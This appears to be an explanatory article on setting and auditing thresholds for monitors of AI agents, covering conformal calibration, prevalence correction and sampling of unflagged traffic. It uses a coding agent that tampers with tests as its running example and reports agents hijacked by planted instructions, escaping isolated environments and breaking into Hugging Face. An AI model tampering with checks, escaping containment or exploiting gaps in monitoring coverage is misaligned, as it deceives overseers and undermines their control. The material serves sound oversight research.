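The obvious method is to choose the lowest threshold that flags no more than 2% of the clean tasks in the sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets, with a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. Each data set had 1,000 cases, about half of them clean. Only about half of the thresholds kept the actual false-alarm rate below the limit, and choosing thresholds by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

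A safer rule leaves a margin that depends on the size of the sample. Suppose the company has the highest scores from m clean tasks, drawn independently from the traffic it will monitor. It sets the threshold at the r-th highest of these scores and flags only tasks that score above it. The future false-alarm rate q is the share of all clean tasks that score above the threshold.

To see how likely q is to exceed a limit α, consider the highest-scoring fraction α of all clean tasks. If q is greater than α, the threshold lies below the whole of this group, so fewer than r of the sampled tasks came from it. Each sampled task has probability α of coming from the group, which gives

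P(q > α) = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1.

Equivalently, q follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r/(m + 1). The 95% quantile is an upper bound on q that holds for 95% of possible samples. The company uses the largest r for which this bound is at most α. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. Statisticians have used similar arguments since the 1940s, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022).

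The strictest choice is r = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest clean score. The sum then has only one term, (1 − α)^m. Requiring it to be at most 0.05 gives the minimum sample size:

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

| Limit on false alarms | Clean units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer clean units, no threshold meets the requirement. Sadhuka and colleagues' algorithm then returns an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm, and its false-alarm rate and sensitivity are both zero.

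A company with only the minimum sample misses more tampering than it would with a larger one. The next table applies the rule to the company's 2% limit. The sensitivities are calculated for tampered and clean scores that follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, spaced so that the probe catches 80% of tampering at a false alarm rate of exactly 2%.

| Clean tasks in the sample | Threshold | Average future false-alarm rate | Sensitivity at that rate |
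|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | Highest score | 0.7% | 66% |
| 500 | 5th highest | 1.0% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 13th highest | 1.3% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 177th highest | 1.8% | 79% |

A large sample need not require many reviews, because only the highest-scoring tasks affect the threshold. The company can draw 1,000 random tasks, rank them by score and review them from the top down until it has found 13 clean ones. It would expect to find about four tampered tasks as well, so it would review about 17 in total, which takes a little over four hours. The unreviewed tasks all score below the threshold. A few may be tampered, but the threshold would still be the 13th clean score even if the sample contained 20 tampered tasks, four times the expected number.

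The company can't easily make up for a lack of independent tasks. Ten attempts at one task count as only one independent task, and the company may learn little about a fourth customer from a thousand tasks from three others. The sample must also be separate from the data used to train the probe or to choose its layer and pooling rule. If the company sets thresholds for five monitors and then picks the best, each has up to a 5% chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance that at least one does could reach 25%. Requiring 99% confidence for each monitor would cap this chance at 5%, but would raise the minimum sample size for a 2% limit from 149 to 228.

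Tied scores also complicate the choice of threshold. *PrefixGuard* (2026) monitors agents by assigning each unfinished run to one of a limited number of risk states, so many runs share a score. With false alarms limited to 10%, the monitor raised no alerts on any test run in 25 of 48 experiments, because successful runs had reached the highest-risk state so often that every permissible threshold excluded it. An earlier version of the code partly hid this problem. The threshold was supposed to lie just above a shared score, but the computer rounded it down to that score, so the tied runs triggered alarms. This made both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate look higher.

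### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, gives a weaker guarantee from fewer cases. It limits the average false-alarm rate over all the samples that the company might have drawn. If k of the m clean tasks score above a threshold, the method uses the lowest threshold for which

(k + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ α.

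Adding 1 amounts to assuming that the next clean task will raise a false alarm. With that task included, each of the m + 1 clean tasks is equally likely to be the new one, so the average stays within the limit.

This rule needs 19 clean units instead of 59 for a 5% limit, and 49 instead of 149 for a 2% limit. With 1,000 clean tasks and a 2% limit, it places the threshold at the 20th highest score instead of the 13th. The future false-alarm rate, averaged over possible samples, is then almost exactly 2%, but there is a 47% chance that the rate for the company's own threshold is above 2%. The excess would probably be small, since the rate would stay below about 2.8%, or 2,800 false alarms a week, in 95% of samples. With 49 clean tasks, that 95% bound is 5.9%.

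An average guarantee suits a company that sets many thresholds, such as one for each customer, because rates that are too high tend to offset rates that are too low. A company that sets one threshold and keeps it for a year relies on a single sample, so it has more reason to want the 95% guarantee.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations. An alarm was raised as soon as any step crossed the threshold. For the stricter guarantee, the paper uses a general upper bound on the error rate instead of the exact Beta calculation. Both methods met their guarantees in these tests, and conformal risk control caught more of the wrong solutions, as expected from its lower thresholds.

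Both guarantees require the clean calibration tasks to come from the same population as future clean tasks. The 95% guarantee also requires the tasks to be drawn independently. Conformal risk control needs only exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration and future tasks is equally likely.

Conformal risk control also applies to losses other than a yes-or-no false alarm, as long as the loss is bounded and never grows when the threshold becomes stricter. For example, *ConfGuard* (2026) monitors language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. It calibrates on whole machine histories to limit the expected share of a healthy machine's time windows that the monitor escalates. In simulations with a limit of 5%, the average share was 2.1% to 3.4% when the calibration and test machines came from the same population.

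The share of alarms that are false does not meet the condition, because it can rise when the threshold is raised. Suppose two tampered tasks score 0.6 and 0.7 and a clean one scores 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, one alarm in three is false, but at 0.8 the only remaining alarm is false. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses like this, their method can miss its target by almost the largest possible amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that, with a fixed list of candidate thresholds, the excess over the target shrinks in proportion to √(log(number of candidates)/n), where n is the number of calibration cases. With 100 candidates and 1,000 cases, that expression is 0.068 before any constant factor, so the guarantee is little help to a company whose limit is a few percent.

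### Four monitors under fixed limits

Gao's audit applied the 95% rule to four settings. The first used McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The second, called LASR, required a monitor to predict whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request before the model began its reply. The third was AgentDojo, with its planted instructions. The fourth, ST-WebAgentBench, required a monitor to predict, before each browser action, whether an agent would fail its task in a customer-management program.

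In each setting, Gao compared a monitor of observable information, a probe on activations, and a joint monitor that combined the two. The observable monitor used only word-based features in the first setting and added forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model in the other three. Gao fixed the thresholds before using the test data and required each monitor to catch at least 80% of true cases at its limit.

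| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, observable | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| High-stakes, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR, observable | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
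| LASR, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| LASR, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, observable | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, joint | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding activations helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, the joint monitor caught 26.5 percentage points more of the high-stakes conversations than the observable monitor (95% interval 15.3 to 42.7) and 10.6 points more of the refusals (7.5 to 13.9). At the 10% limit, the gains were 7.6 and 4.1 points, and the interval for the 7.6-point gain includes zero. In AgentDojo, the joint monitor was no better than the observable one at either limit.

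The joint monitor for high-stakes conversations had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of them at the 5% false-alarm limit. Much of this shortfall comes from the small calibration sample. Gao had 69 clean conversations, so the rule set the threshold at the highest clean score, and the monitor raised false alarms on 0.7% of clean test conversations instead of 5%. The threshold for the 10% limit produced 2.3% false alarms and caught 74% of high-stakes conversations. A threshold that produced 5% false alarms on the same test data would be lower still, so it would catch at least 74%.

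LASR had 372 clean requests for calibration, and its results show more about the signal itself. Even with no margin for sampling error, the activation probe's threshold for the 5% limit would have caught only 75% of refusals. In the published split, 207 of the 969 test requests also appear in the training data. This overlap doesn't explain the result, because the joint monitor caught 71% at the 5% limit on the 762 requests that Gao counts as unseen.

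For AgentDojo, Gao defined the alarm unit as a security case that the agent attempts ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if any attempt without a hijacking scores above the threshold, and as a detection if any hijacked attempt does. The same case can count as both. A secondary probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 hijacked cases. Both results are possible because AUROC compares single attempts, while the threshold had to lie above the highest score in nearly every set of clean attempts. At the 10% limit, this probe caught only 10.5% of the hijacked cases.

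The choice of unit had a large effect. When Gao recalculated the thresholds for a single attempt per case, the observable monitor caught 36% of hijackings at the 5% limit, compared with 5% for ten attempts. But only 14 cases were hijacked on that attempt, and other single attempts gave detection rates as low as 5%. Six of the ten attempts had too few clean cases to set a 5% threshold.

On AgentDojo, the main activation probe also exceeded its 10% limit on false alarms. At its threshold, the calibration data gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false alarm rate, but 14 of the 75 test cases (18.7%) raised false alarms. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

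On ST-WebAgentBench, Gao had 23 independent clean units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The rule therefore set no threshold for any monitor, even though the activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

These results don't show how often activation monitors fail in general. The four settings are not a random sample, and the last three used models with only 3 or 7 billion parameters. Gao analysed the first two settings after seeing earlier results on the same benchmarks. The other two were planned in advance, but both had fewer test cases than Gao had required, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. Gao did not measure the cost of reviewing an alarm or blocking an agent, so the audit can't establish whether any of the monitors would be worth using.

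### Finding the cause and fixing it

If a monitor catches too little or raises too many alarms, the cause may be too few clean calibration cases, poor separation among the highest scores, or a threshold that doesn't carry over to new traffic. Each problem has a different remedy, and applying the wrong one can waste a lot of labelling.

Developers can tell before the test begins that they have too few clean units, because either no threshold qualifies or the threshold has to lie at one of the highest clean scores. Collecting more independent clean units solves this. ST-WebAgentBench would have needed six more for a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate and 36 more for a 5% limit. If more units are unavailable, the developer can accept a higher limit, but 23 units cannot support a limit below 12.2% at 95% confidence. Conformal risk control would have given a threshold for 5% from the same 23 units,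 but with a 31% chance that the true rate exceeded 5%.

More clean cases do not help much when clean and true cases overlap among the highest scores. A developer can check for this problem by measuring how many true cases the monitor would catch if the threshold had no safety margin. If it would still catch too few, as with LASR at 5%, the signal has to improve. *CURA*, a monitor for agents that operate computers, seems to have the same problem. *CURA* (2026) reports detecting 28% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%, and 61% with a limit of 20%. The safety margin explains part of the shortfall, since the actual false-alarm rates were only 2.4% and 15.9%. These figures come from a replay on the runs used to set the thresholds.

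A better source of scores can improve the signal. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's mathematical solutions with a second model trained to judge each step. At a false-alarm rate near 30%, the second model caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions. The small model's own token probabilities, which require almost no extra computation, caught about half.

Another way is to accumulate evidence over several steps instead of reacting to the single worst one. Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier for each step to estimate how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. On questions that require an agent to combine facts from several documents, with the false-alarm rate limited to 40%, this method caught 78% of failures with 31% false alarms. A threshold on the raw scores, set by the same rule for small samples, caught 36% with 12% false alarms.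 Calibrating the scores isn't enough to set the threshold, because when Sadhuka and colleagues calibrated the raw scores and used the limit itself as the cut-off, the false-alarm rate exceeded the limit in some tests.

Schirmer and colleagues found less benefit from accumulating evidence. In their tests, a single threshold on raw scores performed about as well overall and caught failures earlier. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different signals. Sadhuka and colleagues asked a language model to state a probability after each tool call, while Schirmer and colleagues used graded scores from specialised models. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged detection delay only over the failures that a monitor caught, so a method looks slower if it catches additional failures late. A developer should try both methods on the same held-out tasks.

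Training can also focus on low false alarm rates. On LASR, Gao trained a probe to rank cases well only in the range up to 10% false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The method is unproven because Gao tried it after seeing the test results, and a version aimed at the 5% limit caught only 57% of refusals instead of 72%.

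If a threshold doesn't carry over to new cases, it may produce more false alarms on new clean cases than chance would plausibly explain. Suppose the company sets its threshold at the 13th highest score among 1,000 clean tasks, then checks 1,000 new clean tasks and finds 30 above the threshold. If nothing had changed, ranking the old and new tasks together by score would mix them at random, and the probability of finding 30 or more new tasks above the threshold would be about 0.4%. The company should then find out what changed and set a new threshold using clean tasks from current traffic. Adding more tasks from the old population wouldn't fix the problem, because it would only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise.

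The overall false-alarm rate can hide a transport problem in one part of the traffic. At the 5% limit in AgentDojo, the observable monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all clean cases, but both false alarms came from Slack tasks, where the rate was 14.3%. Guaranteeing a limit for each kind of task requires a separate sample of clean units from each. At a 2% limit, the company would need at least 149 clean Python tasks and 149 clean TypeScript tasks, and more if it wanted 95% confidence that both thresholds held at once.

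## Estimating how often the behaviour occurs and how much is missed

The software company's probe flags 2.39% of a week's tasks, but the agent tampers with tests in only 0.5%. The flagged share isn't the rate of tampering, because it leaves out the tampering that the probe misses and includes its false alarms. If θ is the true rate, Se the probe's sensitivity and Sp its specificity, the flagged share m is

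m = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

In the company's week, tampering contributes 0.40 percentage points to m and false alarms contribute 1.99. The flagged share therefore changes little when the agent tampers more or less often. If tampering doubled to 1% of tasks, m would rise from 2.39% to 2.78%.

A monitor can also understate the rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the flagged share is too high when the true rate θ is below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and too low when θ is above it. For the company's probe, the crossover is 0.02/0.22, or 9.1%. If the agent tampered in 20% of tasks, the probe would flag 17.6% of all tasks.

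### Correcting for the monitor's errors

A company that knows its monitor's error rates can solve the equation for θ:

θ = (m + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The same algebra corrects a reviewer's labels, but here it is applied to the probe. The company's figures give an estimated rate of 0.0039/0.78, or 0.5%.

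When the target is rare, the answer depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity the company assumes | Estimated rate of tampering |
|---|---|
| 97.6% | −0.01% |
| 98.0% | 0.50% |
| 98.5% | 1.13% |

An error of half a percentage point more than doubles the estimate, and a slightly smaller error in the other direction makes it negative. The sensitivity matters much less. If the company assumed 70% instead of 80%, it would estimate 0.57%.

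Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate. With n tasks in the traffic, n₀ labelled clean tasks and n₁ labelled tampered ones, it is

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/n₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Suppose the company measured its error rates on 1,000 clean tasks and 50 tampered ones. The standard error of the estimated tampering rate is then 0.57 percentage points, more than the rate itself, and 98% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity. By this formula, the most efficient split is about 70 clean tasks for every tampered one. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a few cases of each kind first to choose the split. Even so, the company would need about 49,000 tasks known to be clean to estimate the rate to within 0.2 points with 95% confidence. The correction is more practical for common behaviour. If the agent tampered in 20%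 of tasks, the company could estimate the rate to within about three points using the original 1,050 labelled tasks.

With few labels, the correction may not be worth making. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 epidemiology result that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one. If the company had only 100 clean tasks, the standard error would be 1.8 points, about as large as the 1.9-point error in the raw flagged share.

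Lee and colleagues cut off their confidence intervals at 0 and 1, since a rate can't lie outside that range. A company that cuts off its estimate in the same way should still report the upper end of the interval. Otherwise, readers could take an estimate of zero as evidence that the agent never tampers, when the company has only misjudged the specificity slightly.

### Prediction-powered inference

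Another approach is to label a random sample of the traffic and use the monitor to make the estimate from that sample more precise. Prediction-powered inference starts with the monitor's average over all the traffic and adds its average error on the labelled sample. A later variant, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the monitor gets. In Fiedler's notation, simplified here, the estimate is

labelled rate + λ × (flagged share of all traffic − flagged share of the labelled sample).

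Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the monitor. PPI++ estimates the λ that makes the variance smallest.

Suppose the company labels 5,000 random tasks and finds tampering in 30 of them, or 0.60%. The probe flags 131 of the 5,000, or 2.62%, compared with 2.39% of all tasks. The sample contains slightly too many flagged tasks, so its tampering rate is probably a little high too. The original method subtracts the whole difference of 0.23 points, which gives an estimate of 0.37%. The best λ for this probe is only about 0.16, so PPI++ subtracts about 0.04 points and gives 0.56%.

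The best weight is small because most of the probe's flags are false alarms, so a few extra flags are weak evidence of extra tampering. An estimate from labels alone would have a standard error of about 0.10 points. The original method would double that, while PPI++ would reduce it to 0.09. The company would gain much more from a better monitor. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1%, PPI++ would be as precise as using labels alone on about two and a half times as many tasks.

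The choice between PPI++ and the Rogan–Gladen correction depends mainly on where the labelled cases come from. PPI++ makes no assumption about the monitor's error rates, but it needs the labelled cases to be a random sample of the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use cases from elsewhere if the monitor has the same sensitivity and specificity on them. For example, the company's probe flags 41% of tasks in a balanced test set. If that set supplied the labelled cases, the original prediction-powered method would estimate the tampering rate in the traffic at 0.50 + 0.0239 − 0.41, or 11.4%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 0.5%.

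Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. Fiedler found PPI++ more dependable in simulations, especially with weak monitors, but the labelled cases in those simulations came from the population being measured. A company that can sample its own traffic should do so, because it can rarely be sure that error rates measured elsewhere still apply.

### Auditing unflagged tasks

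Reviewers who check all 2,390 flagged tasks will find the 400 that involve tampering. That gives the company the probe's precision but not its sensitivity, which also depends on how many cases the probe missed. Its sensitivity would be 100% if it missed none and 10% if it missed 3,600, but the reviewers would see the same alarms either way. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty with a monitor it described in March 2026, saying it could not yet confidently measure the share of misbehaviour that the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic.

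To estimate how many cases of tampering the probe missed, the company has to check some unflagged tasks. Suppose it draws a random 5% of them, about 4,880 tasks, and reviewers find tampering in five. Each sampled task represents 20 unflagged tasks, so the company estimates that the probe missed 100 cases. Because five is a small count, the 95% interval for the number missed is wide, from about 32 to 233. The reviewers found 400 cases among the flagged tasks, so the corresponding interval for the probe's sensitivity is 63% to 93%.

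The audit also gives the rate of tampering without any correction formula. The 400 known cases and the estimated 100 missed cases together make up 0.5% of all tasks, with an interval from 0.43% to 0.63%. This is much more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate because the company has checked every flagged task and is uncertain only about the unflagged ones. At fifteen minutes per task, the audit takes 1,220 hours, about twice as long as reviewing the week's alarms.

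The company could spread this work over time. If it audited 5% of unflagged tasks for four weeks and found 20 cases, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between 72% and 87%, assuming that neither the agent nor the probe had changed. A much smaller audit can be falsely reassuring. If reviewers checked 300 unflagged tasks and found no tampering, the company could be 95% confident only that tampering occurred in no more than about 1% of unflagged tasks. There could still be as many as 970 missed cases, which would put sensitivity as low as 29%.

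#### Sampling some tasks more heavily

Missed cases may be concentrated among the tasks that scored just below the threshold. Suppose the highest-scoring 5% of unflagged tasks contain 70 of the 100 missed cases. The company can then divide the unflagged tasks into two groups, or strata, and sample the high-scoring group more heavily. With the same total of 4,880 reviews, the best split is about 1,260 from the 4,880 high-scoring tasks and 3,620 from the other 92,730.

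Reviewers would expect to find about 18 cases in the first group and one in the second. The company sampled the groups at different rates, so it weights each case by the number of tasks it represents, which is 3.9 in the first group and 25.6 in the second. This gives an estimate of about 95 missed cases, with a standard error of 31. A simple random sample of the same size would have a standard error of 44, and it would need nearly twice as many tasks to reach 31.

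The low-scoring group still needs a substantial sample, because it contains the cases where the probe was most confidently wrong. The 3,620 reviews have nearly a one-in-three chance of finding none of the group's 30 cases. The company should report the interval for each group, and should not assume that a group is free of cases because reviewers found none.

Evidence other than the monitor's score can also define the groups. OpenAI has described using reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions that a model has not helped them, even when the users don't realise something is wrong. The software company could sample more heavily from tasks where a customer soon asked for the same fix again. That might uncover tampering that received a low probe score, but the company would still need to sample tasks without repeat requests.

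An audit made up only of difficult cases can find failures but can't estimate how often they occur. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much a scorer's measured performance can depend on the sample. An automatic scorer judged whether six models had made unsupported claims about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. Its F₁ score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.669 on 550 responses that overrepresented hard cases. On 288 responses balanced across the models and prompts, it was 0.916, and only this second figure described a defined population.

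#### When the auditors make mistakes

An audit can estimate missed cases only as accurately as its reviewers can recognise them. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of clean tasks as tampered, the company would estimate more than 1,000 missed cases instead of 100, so here too someone has to recheck each apparent case.

Rechecking doesn't recover cases that the auditors overlooked. To measure how often they overlook cases, the company can mix known cases of tampering into the audit without telling them. If they find 40 of 50, their sensitivity is about 80%, and the company should divide its estimate of the cases the probe missed by 0.8. The planted cases have to be as subtle as those the probe misses. If the company plants only obvious cases, it will overestimate the auditors' sensitivity and underestimate how many cases both they and the probe miss.

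### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI checks a random sample of unflagged traffic as part of its internal monitoring. It expanded this monitoring after its agents escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a description of the expanded system on 29 October.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on that description, activation probes screen the traffic first. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. If the model flags something, an investigative agent, which can run code and read the monitored agent's full history, reconstructs what happened. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript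 with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the probes did not flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* adds that reinforcement-learning runs for the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

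The random 5% can reveal cases that the probes miss only if the reviewer catches them. Suppose the software company used an output monitor with 80% sensitivity to check its own 5% sample. If the monitor's misses were independent of the probe's, it would find four of the five cases the probe missed, and the company would estimate 80 missed cases instead of 100. If the monitor missed exactly the same cases as the probe, it would find none, and the probe would appear to have perfect sensitivity. The monitor would also flag nearly 100 clean tasks in the sample, which someone would have to investigate.

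The 5% sample provides no evidence about workloads that skip the probes. The reviewer reads that traffic directly, so measuring what the reviewer misses requires checking some of the traffic it passed as harmless. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests, and these could supply this estimate if they draw cases at random and check them by a more reliable method. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the system misses.

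#### The replay and other tests

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitors running. In a statement reproduced in РБК-Україна's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини*, OpenAI says its security staff received an alert about half an hour after the agents got out. OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the evaluation during the original incident, and the break-in at Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after the agents got out.

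The replay gives useful evidence about the timing of alarms. Sensitivity does not measure timing, because an alarm that arrives after the damage still counts as a detection. The replay is much weaker evidence about how often the system would catch such incidents. Even if the trial had been independent, one detection in one trial would rule out only a sensitivity below 5%, at 95% confidence. It was not independent, because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

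In September, a model in a training run exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This shows that the alarm and the human response can work together under real conditions. But OpenAI counts the case as a success because the monitors flagged it, so it can't show how many similar cases the system missed.

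OpenAI also tests its monitors on other recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Since the testers know what happened in each case, they can measure sensitivity directly, but only for the kinds of misconduct they have recorded or thought of. These tests are more useful for comparing monitors than for estimating how much they miss in traffic. Monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two other GPT-5.6 models, though OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had optimised the prompt for Sol.

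Tests of a monitor also leave out traffic that never reaches it. METR and the research group Redwood Research tested the version in use until 21 July and found that about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a monitor reviews 90% of traffic and catches 80% of the misconduct in it, it catches 72% of all misconduct, assuming misconduct is equally common in the unreviewed traffic. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now monitors advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

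Some failures are too rare to measure quickly by auditing ordinary traffic. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting them may take prolonged observation. If the software company's agent did something dangerous in one task per million, the software company would have to watch 3 million tasks, or 30 weeks of traffic, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a monitor that catches 80% of such cases, it would need more than 37 weeks.

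### Comparing two models

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a new model misbehaves less than the old one. A monitor's errors cancel out in this comparison only if they are the same for both models.

Suppose the software company replaces its agent. The new agent tampers in 0.8% of tasks. Its edits are tidier, and the probe's false-alarm rate on clean tasks falls from 2% to 1.5%. The probe's sensitivity is still 80%.

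| | Old agent | New agent | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of tampering | 0.50% | 0.80% | +0.30 |
| Flagged share | 2.39% | 2.13% | −0.26 |
| Corrected with the old agent's error rates | 0.50% | 0.16% | −0.34 |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 0.50% | 0.80% | +0.30 |

If the company reuses the error rates it measured on the old agent, it will conclude that tampering has fallen by two thirds, when tampering has risen by 60%. With a week's tasks from each agent, the drop in the flagged share is about four times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would support the wrong conclusion.

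The algebra shows why a shared correction can't help. With one sensitivity and one specificity for both agents, the difference between the corrected rates is

(m_new − m_old)/(Se + Sp − 1).

For any monitor that is better than chance but imperfect, the denominator is between 0 and 1, so the correction enlarges the difference between the flagged shares without changing its sign. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the corrected difference will too.

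Fiedler found such a reversal in real data when comparing how accurately two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from an exam benchmark. Other language models judged the answers. In one of two subjects, correcting both models' results with a single shared calibration gave a confidently negative estimate of a difference that was actually positive.

Of the two subjects, mathematics and biology, the judges behaved much more consistently in mathematics. In biology, the judge Mistral Large accepted Qwen's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. For Gemma's answers, the gap was nine points and could plausibly have been zero. A second judge showed a similar imbalance, with gaps of 53 and 18 points. The correction divides by this gap, which is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). With a J of 0.09, the shared correction would multiply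 any difference between the raw scores by more than ten.

Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true accuracies differed by five points, with J set to 0.3 for the first model. When J was 0.6 for the second, the shared correction was more biased than the uncorrected scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ stayed comparatively stable because it used labelled answers from each model.

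Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. If the difference is clearly not zero, the models should not share a calibration. This check uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, and it isn't sensitive enough when the target is rare. In the software company's comparison, J is 0.78 for the old agent and 0.785 for the new one, but this small difference comes from the change in false alarms that reversed the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change directly, the company would need about 10,800 clean tasks from each agent.

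Auditing each agent's traffic would be more effective. If the company reviewed all the flagged tasks from both agents and a random 5% of the unflagged ones, it would expect to find that the new agent had tampered in 300 more tasks that week than the other agent, with a 95% margin of about 140, which is enough to show which agent tampered more.

#### Errors that depend on the prompt

The same problem arises when researchers compare one model's behaviour under different prompts. Crayton derives the general rule that the error in a measured difference is the difference between the net errors in the two conditions. The net error in one condition is

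α(1 − p) − βp,

where p is the true rate, α the false-alarm rate and β the share of true cases missed. Even equal error rates don't make the net errors cancel if p differs. This is why the software company's flagged share rises by only 0.39 points when tampering rises by 0.50.

In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer's false-alarm rates ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, but each rate came from only 20 to 38 clean responses, and a statistical test did not establish that the rates differed. A comparison on 300 matched pairs of questions and models gives stronger evidence that the scorer's errors vary with the prompt. With a prompt expressing certainty, the scorer flagged 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than with a neutral one, while a language model used as the reference rater flagged only 2.3 points more, a gap larger than chance would readily explain. Crayton emphasises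 that the reference rater is not ground truth.

Correcting each prompt's results with its own error rates did not solve the problem, because there were too few labels. For another pair of prompts, the scorer measured a difference of 11.3 points and the reference rater measured 7.0. The corrected estimate was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton therefore recommends labelling matched cases from both conditions and estimating the difference directly.

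Matching also helps when the work changes. If the software company's new agent receives harder tasks than the old one did, it may tamper more often for that reason alone. OpenAI addresses this by having different models continue the same set of de-identified production conversations. For agents, another language model simulates the responses from tools. However, a newer model may be better at noticing that the tools are simulated and may change its behaviour. The developer still needs to know the monitor's error rates for each model.

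### Surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for an outcome such as survival. For example, heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed the irregular beats to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on these drugs than on a placebo.

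The irregular beats were a real sign of risk. But a measurement that distinguishes high-risk patients from low-risk ones doesn't necessarily show whether a treatment has changed their risk. The treatment may change the measurement without improving the outcome, or cause harm that the measurement doesn't capture.

The software company's comparison has the same structure. For the old agent, 16.7% of flagged tasks and 0.1% of unflagged ones involve tampering. For the new agent, the figures are 30% and 0.16%. The probe separates tampered tasks from clean ones within each agent's work, but the share of tasks it flags falls when the company switches to the new agent, which tampers more.

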